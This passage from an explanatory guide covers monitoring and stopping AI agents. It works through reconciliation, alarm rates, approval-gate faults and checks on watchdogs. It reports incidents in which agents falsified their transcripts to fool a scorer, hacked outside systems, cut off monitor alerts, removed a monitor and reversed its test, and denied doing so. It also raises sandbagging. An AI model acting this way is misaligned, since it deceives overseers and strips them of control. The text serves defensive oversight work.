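3. It compares the contents of the match. The change must be exactly what the user asked for.
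4. It checks the Provider's decision against the rules and the state of the database at that moment. A refusal also needs a valid reason.
5. It updates its own copy of the database state and moves on to the next request.

The matching rules can be written compactly. If *a* is a successful request, *c* is a database change and Δ(a) is the change that *a* should cause, then

∀a ∃!c: id(a) = id(c) and c = Δ(a)

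∀c ∃!a: id(c) = id(a)

The symbol ∃! means "there is exactly one". The first line catches suppressed and altered requests, and the second catches injected changes. Requiring exactly one match also prevents a single request from explaining two changes.

In the purchasing system, the payments in the log take the place of the requests, and the bank's record takes the place of the database:

| Payment reference | Agents' log | Bank's record | Result |
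|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1,920 euros for chairs | 1,920 euros to the chair supplier | Match |
| 102 | 640 euros for lamps | 6,400 euros to the lamp supplier | Amounts differ |
| 103 | 300 euros for paper | Nothing | Payment missing at the bank |
| None | Nothing | 1,920 euros to the chair supplier | Payment missing from the log |

Laws and colleagues tested the monitor against a Provider that had a 30% chance of tampering with each message. Over 60 seconds, the monitor detected every attack after a brief delay. With the monitor running, SAGA kept about 95% of its normal capacity for the most common type of request. Running several copies of the Provider that must agree on every operation can prevent such tampering, but it left only about 1% of that capacity.

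They also tried sending requests with known correct answers, much like the test payment of 1,001 euros. If an auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds, the Provider attacks each with probability α, and a check detects an attack with probability *q*, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

In the experiment, three useful checks ran every 15 seconds and α was 0.3, so the expected time is about 23 seconds when *q* is 1. It would rise to about 83 minutes if the Provider tampered with only one request in a thousand. Reconciliation examines every request, so rare tampering is no harder to detect with that method.

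These results depend on an honest monitor and on sources that the attacker can't alter. In the experiment, the monitor got the database's contents by querying it, but a compromised database could return false results. The researchers recommend reading the files on disk directly in a real system.

### How long to wait for a match

The two records never arrive at exactly the same moment. The watchdog has to wait long enough for a match to avoid false alarms about payments that are only slow, but not so long that a real discrepancy goes unreported.

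For a waiting time *W*, called the matching window, the false-alarm rate is

FP(W) = 1 − F(W)

where F(W) is the share of genuine matches that arrive within *W*. Laws and colleagues assume that delays follow a log-normal distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. They chose a window of 100 milliseconds, which should almost eliminate false alarms when the Provider and database are on opposite coasts of the United States.

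A bank would need a much longer window. Suppose half of all payments appear in its record within 10 seconds, and the natural logarithm of the delay has a standard deviation of 1. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day could then expect these false alarms:

| Window | Genuine payments flagged | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 500 |
| 30 seconds | 13.6% | 136 |
| 1 minute | 3.7% | 37 |
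| 2 minutes | 0.65% | 6 or 7 |
| 5 minutes | 0.03% | About one every three days |

Waiting five minutes instead of one removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the alert about a missing payment by four minutes, which is easy to accept for office chairs. But the formula works only if the delays resemble those the company measured. A bank that holds transfers over a weekend would cause a burst of false alarms on Saturday, so the watchdog needs separate rules for known delays.

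### The altered transcripts of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

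Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought. Some agents made their transcripts show one action when they had actually run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%.

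These entries were already false when they entered the transcript, so a hash chain would have preserved them exactly without exposing them. Some agents also wanted to erase earlier entries. A chain with an outside anchor could have revealed such erasures, but the investigators saw no agent succeed at this by July 13.

All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It looked for subtler alterations and found none, though a sufficiently good one might leave no sign in the transcript. METR argues that if agents had made alterations that good, some cases between crude tests and perfect deception would probably have turned up too. This is reasonable, but the automated search for altered transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

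The agents didn't seem to be trying to falsify their written reasoning, and they often used it to discuss their plans to deceive the scorer openly. This gave the investigators a second account of events within the same transcript. A watchdog can't count on having one, since an agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write less.

The investigators also checked their copy of the message board against a separate set of transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

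But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The first dataset had been much less complete, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

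The investigators had similar doubts about OpenAI's copy of the message board. Some agents communicated elsewhere, so the copy did not contain every message. OpenAI also made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. A copy from before the agents gained that access would have given them something to compare it with.

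Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

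GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. They could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. Their counts of messages and transcripts are therefore more reliable than their accounts of what particular agents intended.

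According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first made the intrusion public on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

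Hugging Face's records also helped establish when the attack ended. The company reported cutting off the intruders on July 13, and the agents' transcripts support that date. The two records together are stronger evidence than either alone because they came from different organisations.

### What reconciliation cannot settle

Some actions leave nothing outside the log to compare it with. If the planner reads Maria's diagnosis and later uses it to decide which chair to order, that use moves no money and changes no file. The file server may record that the planner opened the assessment, but not what it did with the information. Similarly, Laws and colleagues exclude stolen data from their guarantees because a Provider can copy a user's email address while carrying out every request correctly.

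A search may also find nothing because the records it covers are incomplete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that in the July attack, some data may have left by a route that the reviewed logs don't cover, even if those logs show no bulk copying. The watchdog's report should therefore name the sources and dates it checked, so that readers don't take "no unexplained payments at this bank" to mean that there were none anywhere.

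When two records disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. If the log shows a payment of 640 euros for lamps and the bank shows 6,400, the bank is probably right about what it sent. But the payment agent may have requested the wrong amount, or software between the agent and the bank may have changed it. A network record of the request could help show which happened. Even when the records match, the bank can confirm only that 1,920 euros reached the chair supplier, not that eight chairs reached the office.

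Two records can also agree because they share a mistake. If the payment agent sends the same false amount to the audit log and the company's accounting system, the two will match, but they aren't independent because both depend on the agent. The bank's record is better evidence because the bank creates it when it moves the money.

An outside log can also lose its independence during an attack. OpenAI reports that its agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. The agents would then have had access to any logs that Hugging Face kept only on that cluster, including those an investigator might use to check the agents' transcripts. The purchasing company faces a smaller version of this risk if the payment agent's account can edit the bank statements it downloads. The watchdog should get the statements directly from the bank, through an account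 that no agent can use.

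## Raising alarms and stopping agents

Suppose the watchdog reads the bank's record and finds a payment of 1,920 euros without an approval. If the payment agent still has a dozen suppliers to pay, someone has to hear about this within minutes and be able to stop the agent.

### The path of an alarm

An alarm has to get through five steps before it changes anything, and it can fail at any of them.

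| Step | In the purchasing system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The watchdog finds a payment without an approval | It reads the bank's record only once a day |
| Severity rating | It rates the alarm as urgent | It rates by amount alone, so 1,920 euros counts as minor |
| Delivery | A message goes to the auditor on call | The message goes to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends |
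| Human review | The auditor checks the payment with the manager | After forty false alarms that week, the auditor closes this one unread |
| Action | The auditor cuts off the payment agent's access to the bank | A payment already in the bank's queue still goes out |

The severity rating determines how fast the later steps happen. An agent that has bypassed the guardrail once may do so again with a larger sum, so the rating should cover what it could do next as well as the harm so far. A threshold for automatic action can be too high. In October 2026, two of OpenAI's coding agents interfered with their own monitoring. Neither case reached P0, the top severity level, so the system did not stop the work automatically, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

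The company can require the person who receives an alarm to acknowledge it, and pass the alarm to the next person if they don't do so within ten minutes. The agents must not be able to change the alarm channel, because one of OpenAI's agents turned off a monitor's alerts, as Ghaffary reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026).

The last step can take four forms, from the mildest to the most drastic:

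- **Notify:** A person gets a message, and the agent carries on.
- **Hold:** One action waits for a decision, while the agent continues with other work.
- **Pause:** The agent starts no new steps but keeps its memory, so that it can resume.
- **Terminate:** The run ends for good.

Ending the run may not be enough to stop an agent's actions. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions. In a multi-agent system, the procedure must also cover any helpers the agent started and any requests it has already passed on. If the company terminates only the buying agent, the payment agent may still have the buying agent's last request in its queue.

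### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can read the documentation and code of some of the safeguards around them, and sometimes try to change them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each conversation after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes, it categorizes any suspicious case, rates its severity and alerts people who can investigate.

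In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others that might have gone unnoticed.

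Some alerts led to fixes. In one case, an agent tried several ways around an access restriction, and OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting the instructions made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

These are OpenAI's figures about its own system, and they don't show how many bad runs went undetected. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet measure the monitor's miss rate confidently on real traffic. Nobody knows how many of the tens of millions of runs were bad, so there is no total to compare the alerts with.

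The comparison with employee reports is only weak evidence about missed cases. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because a monitor that misses one case in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). Employees also report only the misbehaviour they notice, which is presumably the more obvious kind, so the figures leave out any subtle case that both the employees and the monitor missed.

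The lack of alerts at the highest level is similarly hard to interpret, because it could mean that no agent schemed or that one schemed well enough to fool the monitor. In a separate OpenAI test, an agent tried to sabotage code, and the monitor performed perfectly. Tests like this can measure a miss rate because the testers know which runs are bad, but OpenAI noted that this one was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

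The monitor also left less than 0.1% of the traffic uncovered, mainly from custom or local setups. That could be up to 20,000 of the 20 million runs, or twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor detects 95% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company then gets:

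- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only 95 of about 10,100 alarms (0.9%) are true. A reviewer would check an average of about 106 alarms for each bad run found. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take one person about 1,680 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work.

In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

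d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Better detection hardly helps here. Catching all 100 bad runs would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00095%, or one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless runs.

OpenAI's monitor must have been much stricter about raising alerts than the one in this example, at least at the moderate level. If it reviewed 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be 0.005% of them, so its false-alarm rate was at most about that. But a monitor can keep its false-alarm rate low by not flagging doubtful cases, which is another reason the miss rate matters.

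The company could raise the alarm threshold, or add a second check that reviews alarms before people do. The last two rows of this table show the trade-off with made-up rates.

| Setup | True alarms | False alarms | Bad runs missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 10,000 | 5 | 1,680 hours |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 80 | 1,000 | 20 | 180 hours |
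| Second check that keeps 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | About 86 | 500 | About 14 | 98 hours |

The second check looks like the better choice, but it may perform worse in practice if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The two-stage check in Anthropic's auto mode cut false alarms sharply but also let more dangerous actions through.

The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every true alarm, but Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. If reviewers in this example recognised half of the true alarms, the company would find 47 or 48 of its 100 bad runs, even though its monitor flagged 95.

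A company can make better use of its reviewers by sending them the alarms about actions it can't undo. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million runs involve a large payment, and 60 of the 100 bad runs are among these. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the monitor raises 57 true alarms and 100 false ones on these runs. More than a third of the alarms are true, and a reviewer can check them all in about 26 hours. The company still has to deal with alarms from the remaining runs, perhaps by checking a sample or grouping those with the same cause.

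The response to an alarm should also depend on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. If the system terminated every run that raised an alarm, it would end 10,000 harmless runs to stop 95 bad ones. This would not be worthwhile if each terminated run lost hours of work. Holding a payment for office chairs until Monday causes very little disruption, so even a fairly unreliable alarm can justify it.

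### Checking before or after an action

OpenAI's 30-minute limit starts when a run ends. If an agent sends a payment in the first minute of a two-hour run, the alert may arrive almost two and a half hours after the payment. The alert can still help the company recover the money or stop the next run.

Checking an action before it runs can prevent it, but the agent has to wait for the answer, and the check can't use the action's result or anything the agent does later. A review of the complete run can show, for example, that several small payments added up to one large purchase. IT Brief UK reports that a shorter delay would make OpenAI's monitor more useful for security and could eventually allow checks before actions.

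The purchasing company could check large payments and emails to outsiders before they go out, because they are hard to reverse. It could review price comparisons and draft orders afterwards.

### The alerts OpenAI sends to developers

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. Its developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The monitor can block the conversation if it finds a possible problem, such as an agent about to make destructive changes that the user may not have wanted.

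Whether it can do so depends on how the developer connects to the model:

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

If the planner and the payment agent use different types of request, OpenAI may be able to stop only one of them. Signing up for alerts doesn't change this.

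The alert contains only an identifier. The developer's software has to request the details, which might not include a reason, and match them with its own records. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history. A company therefore needs its own log to find out what the agent did.

The details can also include a `request_paused` field. A true value means that OpenAI has registered a block on the conversation. According to the documentation, it doesn't confirm that execution has stopped or that anyone has reversed the agent's earlier actions.

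The likely reason is that OpenAI runs the model but the developer runs the tools. If the model has already requested a payment of 1,920 euros, the developer's harness may be sending it to the bank while OpenAI registers the block. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out further actions for that conversation, keep the relevant records, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It also tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically.

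After such an alert, the watchdog should check whether the bank has sent any payment since the block. It should treat the agent as running until the tools' own records show that it has stopped. A false alarm can also do harm, since there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

### Actions that continue after a stop

A company's own software can also let actions through after someone has told it to stop. Many developers build their harness with an agent framework, a ready-made library for running agents and their tools. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks against four rules that a reasonable operator would expect them to follow:

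- While an approval is pending, no action that it is meant to control takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, no action happens a second time.
- After someone cancels a run, or it reaches its time limit, no further action takes effect.

All six frameworks broke at least one rule. Khan tested them with small scripted programs that did not use a language model, so the faults were in the frameworks rather than in a model's behaviour.

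The worst fault occurs when an agent starts two actions in the same step. Suppose the buyer requests approval for the 1,920 euros and also emails the order to the supplier. The framework pauses the payment, but the email goes out while the manager is deciding. If the manager refuses, the company has already ordered the chairs. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had this fault. The sixth, CrewAI, collects human feedback only after the tool has run.

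Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause, but none of the 694 scheduled for afterwards did. A faster manager couldn't prevent this, because the framework completes the whole step before anyone can answer.

Cancellation failed in all six frameworks for at least one kind of tool, so an action could take effect after the operator had seen the run end. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph also repeated actions when a paused run resumed. An agent that paid the supplier just before asking for approval of something else could therefore pay twice. These faults are avoidable. For example, OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a kind of tool it can't interrupt.

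Khan tested whether real models trigger the worst fault by giving four of them three tasks chosen to bring it out. The sensitive action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for a Llama model, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Khan's program put the approval and the action on separate branches, so the action always went ahead if a model requested it together with something else. The rates measure how often models combined requests this way on the chosen tasks. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, models never combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup in the 71 batches Khan examined. GPT-4o did sometimes make two sensitive changes at once. Newer models may behave differently, so a company should test its framework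 rather than rely on its model to request one action at a time.

### A gate, and a watchdog that can only refuse

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Each tool has to submit its action to SoundGate and wait for a release before doing anything. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the duplicate.
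3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise, it releases it.

A hold affects only the submitted action, so the buyer can continue comparing prices while the payment waits. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action. The protection depends on every action going through the gate, the same condition Anderson set for a reference monitor. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released.

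A held payment could wait indefinitely if the manager is on holiday. Khan therefore adds a watchdog that sends an authenticated rejection if nobody decides within a set time. SoundGate then refuses the payment, even if an approval arrives later. In a test with a half-second limit, the watchdog passed all eight checks.

This watchdog can only refuse a held action. If it crashes, no rejection arrives and the payment stays on hold. Khan had already verified a model of the gate for every possible sequence of approvals and rejections, including any the watchdog could cause, so adding the watchdog required no new safety proof.

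The same limit would suit a watchdog that does more than keep time. If the purchasing company's watchdog can refuse held payments but not approve them, a bug in it can delay the chairs but can't send money. The bug could still do harm by making the watchdog refuse the wrong payment, such as the month's wages. The company also has to enforce the limit. If the watchdog authenticates its rejections with the same secret key that managers use for approvals, an intruder who takes over the watchdog may be able to approve payments too.

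### Failing open and failing closed

Every check will be unavailable at some point. When that happens, a system that fails closed blocks the actions that need the check, and one that fails open lets them proceed.

SoundGate fails closed. In one test, Khan killed it mid-session, and the next action did not run. After a restart, it restored its record of earlier decisions from disk and blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. If the record has any damage other than an incomplete last entry, SoundGate won't start until an operator repairs the record, because a cancellation could be missing and the cancelled run could continue.

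A system can also fail open because of an oversight. If a developer forgets to connect a new payment tool to SoundGate, the tool works normally and nobody notices that its payments are unchecked. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block all network connections from the tools except those to SoundGate. The forgotten tool then produces an error the first time an agent uses it, which is inconvenient but makes the mistake easy to notice.

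Review after the fact normally fails open, since the agents don't wait for it. If the monitor is down for a day, a company can queue the day's runs and review them later. Late review is reasonable for draft orders, which people can correct, but not for large payments.

Failing closed can also do harm, because an outage on payday would stop the wages. The company could keep a manual process for urgent payments that requires two people to approve each payment and that agents cannot access. Without one, staff would be under pressure to switch the guardrail off. An intruder could also exploit either design by causing an outage, which would let actions through if the system fails open or halt its work if it fails closed.

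### Response times in two incidents

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, got an alert from its security monitoring. Data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

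Detection took much longer, as the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

The other case began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released in the Australian parliament.

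| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone noticing it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From then to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | Just over 4 days |

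OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing billions of past runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day. Australian government systems had also failed to detect the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

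Services Australia rated the impact as "low" even after it had confirmed the flaw. This may have been right about the data, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But the rating didn't reflect how serious it was for an AI agent to break into a government system. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and Albanese then called it "obviously unacceptable".

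AISI contained its incident about three days after the first unauthorised action and about an hour after staff first noticed the warning. In Australia, the Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after the first unauthorised action and just over four days after staff first noticed the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's comparison of AISI's one hour with the Australian delay uses a different starting point for each.

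AISI also had an easier task because it ran the agents, received the alert and controlled the machines, so it could stop everything without asking anyone. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the records of the agent's run and Services Australia had the portal, so the warning had to pass from one organisation to the other. The purchasing company would face the same delay if its payment agent misused a supplier's website. It should know in advance whom to contact at each supplier, and warnings sent to its own contact address should reach someone on call.

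## Who watches the watchdog

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitor meant to catch misbehaving agents. Both agents were doing routine engineering work inside the company. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected.

On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol cut off the monitor's alerts to people. The monitor kept running and recording its findings, but nobody received them. In the other case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor from a program, then denied doing so when the user asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the change also reversed the test that guaranteed monitoring, so that it required the monitor to be absent. Most reports date this case to 6 October, but The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*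 (2026) gives that as the day the case was discovered, so the monitor may have been missing for longer.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The company was still monitoring the agent, but not the new software.

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring intact, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it and look for a justification. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare paired test tasks, restart agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it works). A paired test could, for example, measure whether an agent removes a monitor more readily than an equally inconvenient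 component unrelated to oversight.

The answer matters more for how OpenAI trains its models than for how the monitor is designed, because under either explanation the agent should not have been able to change the monitor.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give Auto-Review, a reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but it apparently let these two through. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload (any program or agent run that uses the company's computers). It will automatically terminate workloads without a valid safety case, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. Requiring safety cases is probably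 the stronger remedy, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising what an agent is trying to do.

### Four checks on a watchdog

The Sol agent's monitor was running and detecting problems, but its alerts reached nobody. Neither the program that the Astra agent changed nor the newly launched software had a monitor. A monitor with working alerts can also fail to recognise misbehaviour. A second check therefore has to establish that the monitor is running, covers every workload and detects what it should, and that its alerts reach a person.

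All four have to hold for a real bypass to lead to a response. If each holds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a response follows only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

There is a common test for each requirement. The table shows which tests would probably have revealed OpenAI's failures.

| Test | What it confirms | Alerts cut off | Monitor removed | New software never monitored |
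|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The watchdog is running | No | Yes, if each program has its own heartbeat | No |
| Inventory comparison | It covers every workload | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planted test event | It detects what it should | No, because it still recorded findings | Only with an event in that program | Only with an event in that software |
| End-to-end alarm test | Its alarms reach a person | Yes | Only with an event in that program | Only with an event in that software |

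A heartbeat uses the fewest resources of these. Every minute, a checker on another machine sends the watchdog a random number, and the watchdog returns it with a signature and the position of the last log record it has read. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old reply. The position reveals a watchdog that is running but stuck, such as one that has been at record 4,200 for an hour when the log has reached record 4,800.

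The checker also has to allow for lost signals. If 1% of the 1,440 daily signals get lost and each loss raises an alarm, the company gets about 14 false alarms a day. If the checker waits for three missing signals in a row, false alarms drop to about one every two years (1,440 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0014 a day), but a dead watchdog goes unnoticed for about three minutes. This assumes signals get lost independently. A broken network cable would block many in a row, but the company probably wants to know about that anyway.

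The heartbeat doesn't show whether the watchdog's judgements are good. It also can't reveal software that nobody connected to the watchdog, because the checker doesn't expect a signal from that software.

The company needs an inventory of running workloads, and it has to investigate any that haven't recently sent data to the watchdog. In the purchasing system, the hosting provider may list four running agents while the watchdog has data from only three. The fourth is the price-comparison helper that the buyer started.

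*R* has to come from a source the agents can't edit, such as the hosting provider's records or the system that issues credentials. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue these credentials before an incident. The catalogue should include service accounts, access keys and the tokens that one program uses to delegate authority to another.

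An hourly comparison has a 5% chance of catching a helper that runs for three minutes. It also misses an agent that an employee runs on a private laptop, and it counts a workload as covered even if only half of its actions reach the watchdog. The company can close the gap for short-lived helpers by refusing credentials to any workload that hasn't registered with the watchdog. It should also list deliberate exemptions as unmonitored. TechRadar reports that OpenAI did not require this monitoring for models at the level of GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, until these incidents.

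Planted test events show whether the watchdog detects anything. The 1,001-euro payment request that tests the logger can also test the watchdog, if the company varies the test. For example, the company might plant a payment with an expired approval one day and a harmless change to a copy of the guardrail's settings another day.

It takes many such tests to establish a low miss rate. If the watchdog catches all *n* planted events, the highest miss rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level comes from

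(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives roughly 3/n. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 tests, or about ten months at one a day, and the company will probably have changed the watchdog by then. The result also applies only to the kinds of bypass that someone thought to plant.

Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a company uses a model to attack its watchdog, the model could hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the watchdog look better than it is. OpenAI concedes in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". One OpenAI employee who works on monitoring said he was very worried that this was already happening on safety tasks. Although his worry isn't a finding, it is a good reason to include attacks written by people.

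The monitor in the Sol case would have passed all of these tests, because it was running in the right place and recording its findings. Only a test that required a person to respond could have revealed the problem. In an end-to-end test, the company plants an event and waits for the auditor on call to enter a one-time code that appears only in the alert. If no code arrives within ten minutes, the test fails, whichever part is at fault.

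People may respond better to a drill than to a real alarm, especially if the drill is always at the same time each week. Entering a code also doesn't stop anything. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. After an intrusion at a US federal agency, CISA found that the agency had not reviewed its security alerts continuously and had never practised its response plan. Some drills should therefore include cutting off a test agent's access to a test account.

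The company should run these tests on a schedule and after every software change, since both of OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring during a software change. It should also store the tests where the agents can't edit them. The Astra agent was able to reverse the test for monitoring because the test was part of the same code.

### The regress

A program has to run these tests, and that program can fail too. If the heartbeat checker crashes, the watchdog can stop without anyone noticing. The company could add a checker for the checker, but then it has the same problem again. The argument has four premises:

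1. Every component whose failure matters needs a check.
2. A component's own report that it is working doesn't count as a check.
3. The failure of a check matters, because it can hide other failures.
4. The company has a finite number of components.

The first and third premises imply that every check needs its own check, and the second implies that this must be a different component. Because there are finitely many components, the chain of checks must eventually return to one already in it. So either the checks run in a circle, or at least one component goes unchecked and the first premise is false.

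The first premise is the one to reject, because a company only needs the risk to be small enough. Suppose the watchdog and the program that checks it are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. A third program of the same quality would cut this to about 32 seconds, and few companies would pay for a fourth.

The last component in the chain is the root of trust, which the company assumes works correctly. Most practical advice on watching watchdogs amounts to choosing this component well. But the reassuring numbers above hold only if the failures are unrelated, which is seldom true.

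### What shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose two watchdogs each miss 10% of guardrail bypasses. If they fail independently, 1% of bypasses get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If 30% of each watchdog's misses have a cause that makes both fail, about 3.5% get past both.

To see why, let *p* be the miss rate of each watchdog and β the share of failures that they have in common. The joint miss rate is approximately

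βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this gives 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349.

| Share of failures in common | Both watchdogs miss | Out of 1,000 bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 35 |
| 60% | 6.2% | 62 |
| All | 10.0% | 100 |

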